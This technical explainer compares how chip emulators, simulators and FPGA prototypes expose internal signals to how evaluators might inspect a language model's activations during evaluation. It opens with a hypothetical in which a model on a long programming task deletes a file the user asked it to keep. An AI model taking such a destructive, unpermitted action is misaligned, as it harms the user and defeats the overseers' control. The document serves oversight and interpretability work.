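# Full-state inspection of large AI models during evaluation: what hardware emulators and prototypes suggest

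## Simulators, emulators and prototypes, and how a language model runs

Full-state inspection is the ability to read any internal value at any step of a run without having chosen that value beforehand. Chip designers can do this, with trade-offs, on some of the machines they use to test a design before manufacture. People who evaluate large language models, testing what a model can do and how it behaves, mostly work from its input and output text.

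Suppose an evaluator gives a model a long programming task. At step 40,000, after writing about 40,000 fragments of text, the model deletes a file that the user had asked it to keep. The transcript includes the command but not the computation that produced it. The evaluator would like to go back to that step and inspect the computation, including values that nobody had thought to record. A chip designer can usually do this when a design goes wrong on clock cycle 40,000. To see whether the evaluator can too, it helps to start with how chip designers do it and what it requires.

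### What there is to see in a chip design

Nobody can rewire a finished chip, so if it has a fault that software cannot work around, the company has to manufacture a corrected version, called a "respin". According to IEEE's introductory overview, *Hardware Emulation*, a respin costs millions of dollars and causes months of delay. Designers therefore check for faults beforehand, which takes roughly half of a project's time, according to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 people, 320 of them on projects to make custom chips. Many faults still go undetected. Siemens' article on the results, *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), reports that only 5% of the custom-chip respondents said their first silicon was a success, against 14.4% in 2024. Siemens sells machines for this kind of testing and has no reason to understate the problem, but it recruited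 respondents in the same way in both years, so the fall is hard to dismiss.

Before a chip is manufactured, its design exists as code. Designers usually write this code at the register-transfer level (RTL), which describes the chip in terms of registers and combinational logic. Registers hold values, and combinational logic (adders, comparators, switches) computes new values from the registers' current values and external inputs. At each tick of a clock, all registers take on their new values simultaneously. The interval between two consecutive ticks is a clock cycle. A signal is any wire or stored bit in the design whose value can change from one cycle to the next. A state element is a register or memory cell, which holds its value until the next tick.

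A circuit with just two registers, A and B, shows why the distinction matters. Both registers feed an adder whose output, S, is always A + B. At each tick, A takes the old value of B, and B takes S.

| Clock cycle | A | B | S = A + B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Of the three numbers in this example, only A and B are held in state elements. Someone who recorded A and B at cycle 3 could compute S as 2 + 3, and could also compute the values at cycle 4. A real design also receives inputs from outside, and a designer would have to save those too. Every other signal can be calculated from the state elements and the inputs.

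### Three kinds of machine

A simulator is software that does this arithmetic on an ordinary computer. As *ARMOR* (Tang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) describes, the program turns the design into a graph of parts and connections, then works through the parts in order of dependency until it has the state for the next cycle. The order matters because, at cycle 2 in the table, a program that overwrote A with 2 before computing S would get 4 instead of 3. *GSIM* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a common remedy, which is to split each register into two nodes, one for reading the old value and one for writing the new one.

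Since every value passes through the computer's memory, a simulator can show all of them. It is also very slow, because a processor has to compute in sequence what the chip does all at once. Chen and colleagues timed Verilator, a widely used open-source simulator, as it booted Linux on four processor designs. It simulated about 900,000 cycles a second (900 kHz) on a small core with about 10,000 nodes in its graph, but only about 900 cycles a second on XiangShan, a large modern processor with 6.2 million nodes. Their own simulator, GSIM, was 7.34 times faster on XiangShan, or between 6 and 7 kHz. It gets much of its speed from skipping parts of the design where nothing has changed, and in one benchmark fewer than 5% of the nodes needed evaluating in a given cycle. Skipping helps less with AI chips, because more of the chip is busy at any time. For these chips, Tang and colleagues packed many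 narrow operations into single machine instructions, which made simulation 2.7 times faster than with earlier simulators. Even with these gains, simulation remains far slower than a finished processor, which runs at billions of cycles a second.

An emulator is hardware that runs the design far faster than a simulator and can still stop and show any signal, because its makers have built in ways to record and read values. Some emulators are large grids of purpose-built processors, and others are arrays of FPGAs, chips whose internal wiring the user can reprogram. IEEE gives their speed as several hundred kilohertz to a few megahertz. *Broadening the Adoption of Hardware-Assisted Verification with Next Generation Emulation Appliance* (Ganpati, Tamura and Young, 2026), a talk from the vendor Cadence, puts it at about 1 MHz.

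A prototype is the design loaded onto FPGAs to run as near to real speed as possible. It traditionally offers little visibility. Before the run, the engineer picks some signals and builds a tap, called a hardware probe, into the design for each one. While the prototype runs, the signals' values go into a trace buffer, a memory of limited depth that keeps only the most recent values. Vendors report high speeds for prototypes. *Synopsys HAPS-200 and ZeBu-200* (Schirrmeister, 2025) gives up to tens of megahertz for the prototyping machine it introduces, and *Siemens Unveils 3-Piece Emulation and Prototyping Solution* (Hertz, 2024) gives up to 100 MHz for the fastest of the prototypes it describes.

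| | Simulator | Emulator | Prototype |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed on a large design | roughly 1 to 10 kHz | several hundred kHz to a few MHz | a few MHz to tens of MHz |
| What the user can see | every signal | every signal | mainly signals chosen before the run |
| Time to load a changed design | minutes | ten minutes to days | hours to days |
| Cost | an ordinary computer | up to millions of dollars | a few hundred dollars for a small board, far more for a large system |

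Emulators and prototypes are less distinct than the columns suggest. The "up to" speeds in vendors' announcements assume a favourable design, and Rahman, Saha and colleagues (2026) find in their survey of the field, *Emulation-based System-on-Chip Security Verification*, that both run at megahertz speeds once the chip is large. Cadence says its own prototyping machine is only three to five times as fast as its emulator. Synopsys (2026) has announced systems of twelve FPGAs that a team can configure as either an emulator or a prototype, and Schirrmeister says that teams could switch the previous generation of that hardware between the two by changing the software and cabling. On such a machine, how much the engineer can see depends largely on which of the two the team chooses.

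Set-up time varies with the kind of hardware. Skymizer, a Taiwanese company that designs chips for running language models, reported in the Cadence talk that its design, a small one, took about ten minutes to compile for a processor-based emulator and about twelve hours for FPGAs. Large designs take hours or days on FPGA-based emulators, according to IEEE. The delay matters most on a prototype, where an engineer who probed the wrong signal may have to recompile before looking at the right one.

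Prices are harder to establish, since none of these vendors' announcements includes one. *Manticore* (2023), a paper on a cheaper way of speeding up simulation, puts commercial emulation platforms at millions of dollars. *ZynqParrot* (Ruelas-Petrisko, Gilani and colleagues, 2025) calls them unaffordable for academics, hobbyists and startups, and proposes testing a design one block at a time on boards that cost $300 each. The most specific figures date from 2013, when DeepChip, a newsletter for chip engineers, listed the top emulators at 2 to 5 cents per gate (a gate is the smallest unit of logic) and the cheapest FPGA systems at a quarter of a cent to one cent. At those rates, a billion-gate emulator would have cost $20 million to $50 million. Prices per gate have presumably dropped since, but designs have grown, and Hertz reports customers asking Siemens for machines that hold up to 40 billion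 gates. Even firms that own emulators ration them, and Rahman and colleagues describe several projects booking time on one shared machine.

Booting Linux is a common example of the emulator's speed advantage, because a chip that runs Linux has to boot it before any other program can start. Rizzatti (2016), in *Hardware emulation to debug embedded system software*, estimated that this would take more than 28 years on a simulator running at about 10 cycles a second, and as little as 15 minutes on an emulator. Both figures favor emulators. Twenty-eight years at 10 Hz is about 8.8 billion cycles, and an emulator would have to run at nearly 10 MHz, faster than most do, to finish them in 15 minutes. At 1 MHz the boot takes two and a half hours. Verilator, at the 900 cycles a second that Chen and colleagues measured, would need about 114 days, and GSIM a little over two weeks. The speedup is therefore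 closer to a thousand than to the million in Rizzatti's example, but it still cuts the boot from weeks or months to hours.

Faster machines also change how engineers search for a fault. Rizzatti's *Hardware Emulation* describes a search that starts from a run of several billion cycles. A software debugger narrows the fault down to a few million cycles, and hardware engineers then examine signals inside that window. An evaluator with a long transcript would probably work the same way, reading the text first and asking for internal values only around the few steps that look wrong.

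The evaluator should not put the whole model on an emulator, though. Skymizer has tried something close to this to test its chip. Producing two tokens with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model, took 5.2 days on a simulator and 20 minutes on the emulator. At ten minutes a token, the run would reach step 40,000 after about nine months, and the evaluator would then see every wire in the chip, which is not what they need to inspect. Chip designers' practice of stopping a run, looking at anything, saving the state and running again might still carry over. Whether it does depends on how a language model runs.

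### How a language model runs

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible continuation. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream.

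The token then passes through a stack of layers, several dozen of them in a large model. Each layer has two parts, and each part reads the residual stream and adds its result back in. Leaving out some rescaling, and writing x for the residual stream:

x ← x + Attention(x)

x ← x + MLP(x)

Attention is the part that moves information from one token to another. From each token's vector, the layer computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query q with the key k of that token and of every earlier one, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses these to take a weighted sum of the values v:

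Attention output = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, where aⱼ = softmax(q·kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the length of a key, and softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. A layer does this many times in parallel with different queries, keys and values, and combines the results. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a large matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original length. In a mixture-of-experts model, the layer has many MLPs, or "experts", and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The model doesn't run the others for that token, so it can have far more weights than it uses at any one step.

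Weights are the numbers in these matrices. Training sets them, and they stay the same during a run. An activation is any number the network computes on the way from input to output, such as an entry in the residual stream, a key, an attention weight, a value halfway through an MLP, or a router's score. The evaluator wants to see the activations at step 40,000, and there are a great many of them.

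After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In a step called sampling, the program uses these probabilities to choose one token, usually with some randomness. It then appends the token to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

Generating text this way has two phases. In prefill, the model processes text that is already known, such as the user's request or the contents of a file, so it can process all the tokens in parallel. In decode, the model generates new tokens one at a time, because each depends on the one before. A model on a long task alternates between the two. It writes a command in decode, the command runs, and the model processes the output in another prefill.

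Later tokens cannot affect earlier ones in these models, so a token's keys and values do not change once the model has computed them. The program therefore stores them in a KV cache. At step 40,000, it runs only the newest token through the layers, and attention reads the cached keys and values of the 39,999 earlier tokens. Without the cache, the program would have to run those earlier tokens through every layer again.

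Companies that offer a model to many users run it on a serving engine, software such as vLLM or SGLang built to make this fast. In decode, a GPU spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, and one fetch can serve many users as easily as one. The engine therefore batches the next steps of many requests together. Requests join and leave the batch between steps as they start and finish. A large model does not fit on one GPU, so the engine divides its matrices, layers or experts among several. When the evaluator's model reaches step 40,000, different GPUs therefore produce different parts of that step's activations, in the same arrays as those for other users' requests. The engine reuses the memory holding most of these activations in well under a second.

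### What corresponds to what

A token step corresponds to a clock cycle in that it is the natural point to pause and inspect the model, though a GPU goes through millions of its own clock cycles to produce one token. An activation corresponds to a signal, and a hook corresponds to a hardware probe. A hook is code that a programmer adds to the model's code to copy out an activation or change it. The text so far and the KV cache seem to correspond to the state elements, because the model carries them from one step to the next. Adding a hook is easier for an evaluator than adding a hardware probe is for a chip designer. Activations are already numbers in a computer's memory, so a hook takes a few lines of code, while a probe can take a night of compiling. But the code that is easy to hook is generally not the code that serves models at full speed, and an engine with a few hundred other requests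 in its batch has no obvious point at which to pause for one of them.

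## How an emulator stops a chip design and shows every signal

The end of a clock cycle is a natural point to pause an emulator. An engineer can stop the whole design there, read any signal, change a value and let the run continue. The emulator does not have to record every signal, because it saves a small share of the values and computes the others when an engineer asks for them.

### A debugging session

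A session starts when software compiles the RTL code into a form the emulator can load. According to Cadence's *Best Verification Throughput for Pre-Silicon Verification and Debug*, a team can compile a design of about a billion gates three times a day for Palladium Z3, the company's current emulator. The design also needs something to communicate with. Some teams connect the emulator to physical equipment, such as a PC or a network, in a setup called in-circuit emulation. Others use a testbench, a software model of the chip's surroundings.

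The engineer then starts the run and sets a trigger, a condition on the design's signals that the emulator checks at full speed. A trigger can have several stages. In an example from Ganpati and colleagues, the emulator waits for one block of the chip to finish initializing, then for a write to a particular memory address, then for an error. The engineer can change the condition without recompiling. In *Emulation Debugging*, the documentation from Aldec, a smaller vendor, a trigger releases the samples the machine has collected, while a breakpoint stops the design's clocks and returns control to the engineer.

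An emulator always stops the design's clocks between cycles. A simulator performs its operations one after another, so a user can pause it after any of them, even mid-cycle. In an emulator the whole design runs at once. Partway through a cycle, new values are still spreading from the registers through the gates, so some wires still carry values from the cycle before. Engineers lose little by waiting for the values to settle at the end of the cycle, because the registers take in only the settled values at the clock tick.

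Anything connected to the emulated design has to stop when the design does, which is possible with a testbench but not with a live network. In Rizzatti and Starr's *Hardware Emulation: ICE vs Virtual* (2016), slides from the chip-verification conference DVCon, Alex Starr of AMD warns against stopping the clocks while live equipment is attached.

Once the design has stopped, the engineer can look anywhere in it. Kunal Doshi, an emulation engineer at Microsoft, gives an example in Electronic Design's *What’s the Difference Between the Palladium Emulator and an FPGA* (2025). A design that should connect to four solid-state drives connects to none of them, and the fault could be in the hardware or its software. On Palladium, the engineer picks the relevant signals during the run and views their waveforms, which are plots of each signal's value over time. On FPGA platforms, Doshi needs hardware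 probes chosen before the run. Microsoft buys emulators and does not sell them, so this comparison is better evidence than a vendor's. The engineer can also inspect memory, and on Aldec's machines can read and write a memory block by its name in the source code.

The engineer can also force a signal, which means holding it at a chosen value and releasing it later. Once the value is set, the clocks restart and the run continues with it. Ganpati and colleagues recommend forcing signals to create conditions that the tests never produce.

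If the cause of a fault lies further back, the engineer returns to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the design's entire state. Tech Design Forum's *Hardware emulation gets smarter with save-and-restore for debug* gives timings for a design of 50 million gates running at 400 kHz. Saving a checkpoint every 20 minutes added about 20 seconds and 20 MB each time, and restoring one took another 20 seconds. An engineer investigating a failure just after the 40-minute mark could restart from the checkpoint saved at that point. One of the article's two authors worked for Mentor, which made the emulator, but saving checkpoints added less than 2% to the running time, so the method would be worth using even if the real figure were several times higher. The emulator cannot save a software testbench in the same way, so it records all the traffic between the testbench and the design and replays it in the second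 run.

### Computing the signals that nobody recorded

A small circuit shows how the machine can display a signal that it never saved. The circuit has two registers, A and B, one input from outside, X, and three gates:

P = A XOR X (1 if A and X differ)

Q = A AND X (1 if both are 1)

R = Q OR B (1 if either is 1)

At each tick, A takes the value of P and B takes the value of R. The circuit counts the 1s arriving on X but has only one bit, A, to count with. B is a warning flag that goes to 1 when the count overflows and stays at 1.

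| Clock cycle | X | A | B | P | Q | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the engineer stops at cycle 4, finds the flag up, and wants to know why. The emulator has saved A and B at cycle 0 and X at every cycle, a total of 7 bits compared with 30 in the full table. It reruns the circuit from A = 0 and B = 0 with the recorded values of X, which recovers A and B at every cycle. Any gate's output can then be calculated in one line. Q is 1 AND 1 = 1 at cycle 2 and 0 at every other cycle, so the overflow happened at cycle 2. To check, the engineer can return to cycle 2, force Q to 0 for that cycle only, and see that B stays at 0.

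*Reconstruction engine for a hardware circuit emulator*, an expired patent by Marantz, Selvidge and colleagues, describes how to do this on a real design. During the run, the emulator takes a snapshot of the state elements at intervals, for example every 10,000 clock periods, and records the inputs continuously. When an engineer asks about part of the run, the emulator loads an earlier snapshot and moves forward one clock transition at a time, applying the recorded inputs and copying out the state elements at each step. Software on a workstation then traces back from the requested signal through the gates until it reaches registers or inputs, and evaluates only the gates along the way. To compute Q, it would need A and X but not B.

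Memories and certain loops of gates need special treatment. Marantz and colleagues record what each memory outputs at every clock period, as if it came from outside the chip, rather than copying the memory into the snapshots. Some designs contain loops of gates with no register in them, so working backwards never reaches a saved value. The emulator cuts each of these loops at one point and records the value there.

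By the patent's estimate, state elements make up less than 10% of the signals in a typical design. Aldec's software chooses which signals to save by analyzing the design to find the minimum set from which it can compute all the others. The company calls these signals "basal probes". The software makes this choice automatically, so the engineer does not need to know in advance which signals will matter.

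*ODIN-Based CPU-GPU Architecture with Replay-Driven Simulation and Emulation* (Dorairaj, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes putting an Intel design that combines a processor with graphics cores onto 64 FPGAs. The design needed about 36 million registers. One snapshot of them, at one bit each, would take up 4.5 MB, about as much as a photograph, and the memories would add to that.

Computing waveforms on the workstation used to be slow. Electronic Design's *Multi-Billion-Cycle Tests Require Comprehensive Debug*, by a marketing director at Synopsys, describes engineers waiting an hour or more for their first waveform on many emulators. But after the rerun, the state at every cycle is known, so a workstation can compute different parts of a waveform in parallel. Chang (2025), in *Fast Emulation Requires Fast Debug! This Is How It is Done*, reports that Cadence's latest software, which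 spreads the work over many processor cores, produces waveforms twice as fast. Qassid and Jolley's *Finding Hidden Bugs In Deep Cycles*, a Synopsys tutorial, reports that each signal appears in less than a second for a 500,000-cycle capture of a 2.5-billion-gate design.

All of this depends on the second run exactly repeating the first. The Synopsys article in Electronic Design gives an example where it doesn't. A cache fault in a tablet computer's design corrupts the web browser's code early in the boot, and the browser crashes when somebody opens it billions of cycles later. The engineer reruns the test to catch the fault earlier, but physical equipment never repeats its timing exactly. This time the fault corrupts a different program, so the trigger set for the browser is useless. Recording the inputs solves most of this problem, but engineers must also remove randomness inside the design.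 Dorairaj and colleagues had to switch off random delays that their company had added to make its tests more thorough.

Saving a little data and recomputing the rest might also work for a language model's activations, if a second run produced the same numbers.

### What full visibility costs on three kinds of emulator

Emulators differ in how they get the state elements out of the machine. In *The Great Divide*, Rizzatti (2026) traces three architectures that emerged in the 1990s and that vendors still sell.

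Cadence's Palladium is a processor-based emulator, with a large array of very simple processors that evaluate logic gates. A diagram in Cadence's *Verification Futures* (2019) shows that the compiler sorts the gates into levels, so that the processors evaluate each gate only after the gates that feed it. Every signal is already data in the machine, so engineers can view any signal at run time without preparing for it during compilation. Cadence says this doesn't slow the emulator. It runs at only about 1 MHz, and Rizzatti adds that these machines use more power than the alternatives and need expensive water cooling.

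Siemens' Veloce uses custom FPGAs, programmable chips designed only for emulation. They include debugging circuits and memory for probing signals, so Veloce also gives full visibility without recompiling. These additions leave less room for the design, so a large design needs more chips with longer wires between them. Rizzatti reports that this often kept big configurations below 1 MHz.

Synopsys' ZeBu uses commercial FPGAs, which are the fastest option. Synopsys (2022) reported up to 19 MHz on one model. But these FPGAs aren't designed to show their contents on every cycle. Each has an internal network for loading a new configuration, and the emulator can run that network in reverse to read the registers, which is called readback. *100% Visibility At MHz Speed* (Omidian, Hung and Gaitonde) explains that readback is slow because the network moves data in blocks of 2,976 bits, so reading a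 single register means fetching a whole block, and the design has to stop while this happens.

| | Processor-based | Custom FPGA | Commercial FPGA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example | Cadence Palladium | Siemens Veloce | Synopsys ZeBu |
| Speed | about 1 MHz | often below 1 MHz on large designs | up to 19 MHz, less on large designs |
| How values get out | built-in trace memory | built-in probing memory | readback, or added scan chains |
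| Price of full visibility | power and cooling | fewer gates per chip | a large slowdown during capture |

In the 2016 DVCon slides, Rizzatti wrote only that full visibility "compromises significantly" the speed of FPGA-based machines. In *CDNS says Hogan missed FPGA compile time, Rent's Rule, probing*, Schirrmeister (2013) put the slowdown at up to 300 times. He worked for Cadence then and was attacking its rivals, but he now works for Synopsys and promotes FPGA-based machines.

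Omidian and colleagues, who worked for the FPGA maker AMD, give better numbers. They add a second copy of every register and link the copies into scan chains, along which values move out one position at a time. With 32 chains working in parallel, a design could run ten times faster than with readback while exporting every register on every cycle. The paper also claims speeds above 1 MHz, against 1 to 10 kHz for a typical emulation design (presumably one that is read out every cycle, since emulators otherwise run much faster). The megahertz claim is hard to square with the paper's own formula:

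design speed = scan clock speed / (registers per chain + 2)

Its larger designs have about 200,000 registers, or 6,250 per chain. For a design that size to run at 1 MHz, the scan clock would have to exceed 6 GHz, which is far beyond any FPGA. With a more realistic scan clock of 500 MHz, the formula gives a design speed of 80 kHz. The higher speeds probably came from exporting fewer registers or using more chains.

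Schirrmeister and De Schutter (2026), in *Software-Defined Hardware-Assisted Verification*, report that Synopsys's debugging throughput has improved four to eight times since 2023, partly through software updates to readback. This narrows the gap, but capturing every register on every cycle still seems to slow a commercial-FPGA machine by at least a factor of ten. Omidian and colleagues describe the usual workaround, which is to export the registers only once every N cycles. The design can then run N times faster, and software can fill in the cycles between from the recorded inputs. Rizzatti concludes that commercial FPGAs now suit AI chips best because long workloads make speed especially important. Rizzatti's article appeared in a website section devoted to Synopsys, but the reasoning holds for any team that needs full visibility only briefly.

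### What stays out of reach

No emulator records everything all the time, because there is too much data. At 1 MHz, each gate produces a million bits per second, so a design with 100 million gates produces 100 trillion bits, or 12.5 TB, per second. Tech Design Forum, the source of this calculation, gives 100 TB because it mistook bits for bytes. A design with 40 billion gates would produce 5,000 TB per second. Saving only the state elements cuts the data by a factor of ten or more, but the remainder is still too much to record continuously. According to the article, even with compression and other savings, generating debug data throughout a long run can slow an emulator by up to 100 times.

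Trace memory therefore covers only part of a run. In 2013, according to Schirrmeister, Palladium could hold a million cycles with every signal visible, 2.5 times as many as Veloce. At 1 MHz, a million cycles last one second. According to Ganpati and colleagues, Palladium Z3 can now hold up to 80 million samples for signals that the engineer selects during the run. That covers 80 seconds at the same speed, while a billion-cycle Linux boot takes about 17 minutes.

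Emulators also simplify the electronics. A simulator can mark a signal as X, meaning unknown, or Z, meaning that nothing is driving the wire. An emulator's hardware normally has only 0 and 1. If a designer forgets to give a register a starting value, a simulator shows an X that spreads to everything the register affects. On an emulator, the register starts as a 0 or a 1, and the design may appear to work. Cadence sells an add-on that emulates all four values. Emulators also omit exact timing. An emulator runs its clock slowly enough for every signal to settle, so it won't reveal a signal that would arrive too late on the real chip. Engineers use separate timing-analysis software to find those.

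### Narrowing the search

Full waveforms are practical only for a short window, so engineers have to find the right one first. In *Hardware emulation for multi-level debugging methodology*, Rizzatti (2017) adds a step to the search from software down to signals. Once a software debugger has narrowed the run to a few million cycles, monitors and assertions reduce these to a few thousand. An assertion is a rule about the design, such as "this queue never overflows", that raises an alarm in the cycle when the design breaks it. The emulator runs these checks in hardware, so they barely slow it down. The engineer requests full waveforms only after the checks have narrowed the window.

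Qassid and Jolley work through a case on a ZeBu emulator. The design has several processor cores, each of which boots Linux in about a billion cycles. Throughout the run, the emulator logs each core's messages, records the design's inputs and saves its state at intervals. Most of the cores reach a login prompt at about cycle 979 million, but core 3's messages stop at cycle 2,485,469. A log of every instruction core 3 executed shows it stuck from cycle 2,519,029, about 34,000 cycles after its last message. The engineers restore a state saved before the hang, replay the inputs and capture every signal around the hang.

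The cause of a fault can occur long before the first symptom. Tech Design Forum says the gap is usually a few million cycles, so the nearest checkpoint or the one before it is usually early enough. With a fault like the one in the tablet's cache, the engineer may have to go back through many checkpoints. Without checkpoints, a wrong guess about the window takes a long time to correct. In an account published by Cadence, an AMD engineer describes missing the failure point, then having to book another multi-hour job and wait for the next free slot on the emulator.

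Qassid and Jolley also report how long full capture takes when an FPGA machine must stop and read its registers after every cycle. They ran a similar design at 100 MHz on a Synopsys prototype, and it reached the hang in 25 milliseconds. Capturing 100,000 cycles around the hang takes about an hour. At that rate, capturing the whole boot would take nearly 14 months.

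## How a prototype is debugged with probes chosen in advance

Because full capture is slow, engineers see most of a prototype's run only through hardware probes. On a large design, choosing the wrong signals to probe can waste a day.

### The built-in logic analyzer

The standard tool is a logic analyzer that the engineer compiles into the design. A laboratory logic analyzer is a separate instrument wired to a circuit board, so it cannot reach signals inside an FPGA. FPGA makers therefore supply an analyzer as a block of logic that sits on the FPGA next to the design. AMD's version is the Integrated Logic Analyzer (ILA).

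OpenTitan's *Debugging on an FPGA with an ILA*, a guide from an open-source chip project, describes the procedure. The engineer reads the RTL code, decides which signals are probably involved in the fault, and adds a few lines of code that connect them to the analyzer. They also set the depth of the trace buffer, which uses memory on the FPGA, and the guide suggests 4,096 samples. Then they compile the whole design, load it onto the FPGA, set a trigger condition on the connected signals, and start the test. When the condition occurs, the analyzer saves its samples and displays them as waveforms.

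A breakpoint on an emulator stops the design, but this trigger only determines when the trace buffer stops recording. Until then, the buffer records continuously, overwriting its oldest samples. By changing the trigger's position in the buffer, the engineer can keep samples from before the event, after it or both. At 100 MHz, 4,096 samples cover 41 microseconds. If the cause came a millisecond earlier, the engineer has to set an earlier trigger and restart the test. If the cause is in a signal with no hardware probe, they also have to recompile, which takes tens of minutes to a few hours on OpenTitan's design.

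Wei, Laeufer and colleagues (2024) describe a typical search in *Zoomie*. They were prototyping a chip with several million gates, and one of its accelerators would return part of a result and then hang. They first compiled in two logic analyzers, one on the accelerator's arithmetic and one on its load-store unit, which fetches data. The arithmetic was correct, but the load-store unit had stopped supplying inputs. They recompiled with analyzers on the load-store unit and the system bus, and found that the bus had answered every request. A third compile showed that the memory management unit, which translates addresses, had stopped responding to the load-store unit. For the fourth, they put a large analyzer inside the memory management unit and found a badly implemented handshake. A fifth compile tested the fix. Each guess about where to look was sensible, and each compile took about two hours.

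Connecting more signals each time saves compiles, but the FPGA's memory limits how many it can record. AMD's *ILA Parameters* (2020) lists maximums of 512 ports, 1,024 bits per port and 131,072 samples. Recording all of those roughly 524,000 signals to that depth would take 8.6 GB, far more memory than an FPGA has. OpenTitan warns that even a few thousand wires are often too many, and advises engineers to be generous with control signals and selective with data.

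eeNews Europe's *Tackling large-scale SoC and FPGA prototyping debug challenges* shows how quickly the memory runs out. The article gives 1,024 signals as the limit for FPGA vendors' tools at the time. Recording 1,024 signals for 1,024 cycles produces about a million bits, which fill 29 blocks of on-chip memory. In the article's example, the FPGA has 96 blocks and the design needs 86 of them. The remaining ten could hold about 360 signals for 1,024 cycles, or 36 signals for 10,240 cycles. Even with all 1,024 hardware probes, an engineer working on a design with 10 million signals would see about one in 10,000.

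According to the same article, recompiling commonly takes 8 to 18 hours, so choosing new signals is often a "go home event". The article is more than a decade old, and its author worked for Tektronix, which was selling an alternative. That range still seems plausible for large designs. Jolley (2021), in *Finding Hardware Bugs Faster with Full Visibility Debug*, writes that changing the hardware probes on a high-capacity prototype still takes many hours, though Jolley's employer, Synopsys, also sells a product to address this problem.

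### Getting more from each compile

Engineers can reduce the number of recompiles by connecting more signals than they record. In one arrangement that eeNews Europe describes, a switch divides 1,024 signals into eight groups of 128, and the engineer selects a group during the run. The trace buffer then needs an eighth of the memory. But signals in different groups never appear in the same recording, so the engineer has to guess which ones belong together. Tektronix's tool used a more flexible switch, compressed the recordings, and computed some signals from others, as an emulator does. Tektronix estimated that recording 30,000 signals revealed about 100,000.

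Engineers can also move an existing hardware probe without recompiling the whole design. AMD's *Using Vivado ECO Flow to Replace Existing Debug Probes* (2023) explains how to disconnect a logic analyzer from one signal and connect it to another after the software has laid out the design on the FPGA, leaving the rest of the layout unchanged. This saves time, and AMD also warns that a full recompile may hide the bug. A new layout changes how long signals take to travel between gates, so a fault that depends on timing can disappear when the engineer recompiles to add the probe meant to catch it. The method works only if the design already contains a logic analyzer.

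### More signals or more speed

The shortage of on-chip memory has a straightforward solution, which is to record to memory outside the FPGA. Synopsys does this on HAPS, its line of prototypes. Nohl (2021), in *Faster Prototyping with HAPS*, says that an engineer can record up to 2,000 signals per FPGA with the design running at 20 MHz, or 250 signals at 160 MHz. Multiplying signals by speed gives the same data rate in both cases:

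2,000 × 20 million = 250 × 160 million = 40 billion bits per second

| Signals per FPGA | Speed | Data per second | Cycles that fit in 16 GB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 20 MHz | 5 GB | 64 million |
| 250 | 160 MHz | 5 GB | 512 million |

Nohl gives 16 GB as the amount of external memory. If a single FPGA used all of it, the recording would last 3.2 seconds at either setting, compared with the microseconds or milliseconds that fit on the chip. The main limit is now how fast data can leave the FPGA, rather than memory capacity, so an engineer who wants eight times as many signals has to run the design at an eighth of the speed.

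Prototypes are far from being able to export every register at full speed. The Intel design that Dorairaj and colleagues put on 64 FPGAs had about 36 million registers, or roughly 560,000 per FPGA. Exporting all of them on every cycle, at 40 billion bits per second from each FPGA, would limit the design to about 71 kHz, which is slower than an emulator.

Parris (2021), in *Upgrading FPGA Prototyping for RTL Debug Productivity*, reports that the newer HAPS-100 captures four times as many signals as the previous generation, and Schirrmeister reports another fourfold increase in debugging bandwidth for HAPS-200. Even with a sixteenfold gain, an engineer would record only tens of thousands of signals in a design with many millions.

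A large set of hardware probes can still leave out the important signal. Jolley describes engineers who run a prototype for days until a complicated trigger fires, and then find that they did not select the signals they need. Synopsys therefore added the full capture that Qassid and Jolley used on the hang in core 3, and the hardware probes trigger it. Jolley writes that Synopsys expected customers to use this mainly on designs that had locked up, where one snapshot may be enough. Most instead use it to step through long stretches of a run, sometimes tens of thousands of cycles.

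### Zoomie: stopping part of a prototype

Wei and colleagues built Zoomie, an open-source tool that can stop a design running on an ordinary FPGA board, read its state and change it. Their paper explains the mechanism, including the difficult parts, in more detail than vendors usually do.

The engineer first names the part of the design to examine, which can be as large as a whole processor tile. Zoomie wraps this part in a controller that can stop the part's clock with a switch called a clock gate. Stopping the clock freezes the part at an exact cycle, and every register keeps its value. Everything outside the wrapper keeps running.

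This creates a problem at the boundary. Hardware blocks usually pass data with a handshake, in which the sender raises a "valid" wire when it has data and the receiver raises a "ready" wire when it can take some. A transfer happens in every cycle when both wires are high. If the engineer freezes the sender while its valid wire is high, the wire stays high, and the receiver, which is still running, treats each new cycle as another transfer. It could take in the same item ten times in ten cycles, and the whole system might hang.

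Wei and colleagues put a pause buffer on each connection between the frozen part and the rest. The buffer takes over the handshake so that a transfer already under way can finish correctly. If one side freezes in the same cycle as a transfer, the buffer repeats the transfer for that side when it resumes. The team proved mathematically that the buffers follow the rules of the handshake. A serving engine would need a similar mechanism to pause one request without disturbing the others in its batch.

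Once the part has stopped, Zoomie uses readback to fetch the value of every register and memory in it, and matches the values to their names in the source code. The team's FPGA has three chiplets, which are separate pieces of silicon in one package, and its maker had not documented how to read the secondary ones. The researchers placed a register with a different constant on each chiplet and tried commands until they could read all three. They found that writing to an undocumented register passes control to the next chiplet in a ring. Zoomie reads only the regions that contain the chosen part, which takes 0.38 to 0.40 seconds per chiplet, compared with 33.6 seconds without this optimization.

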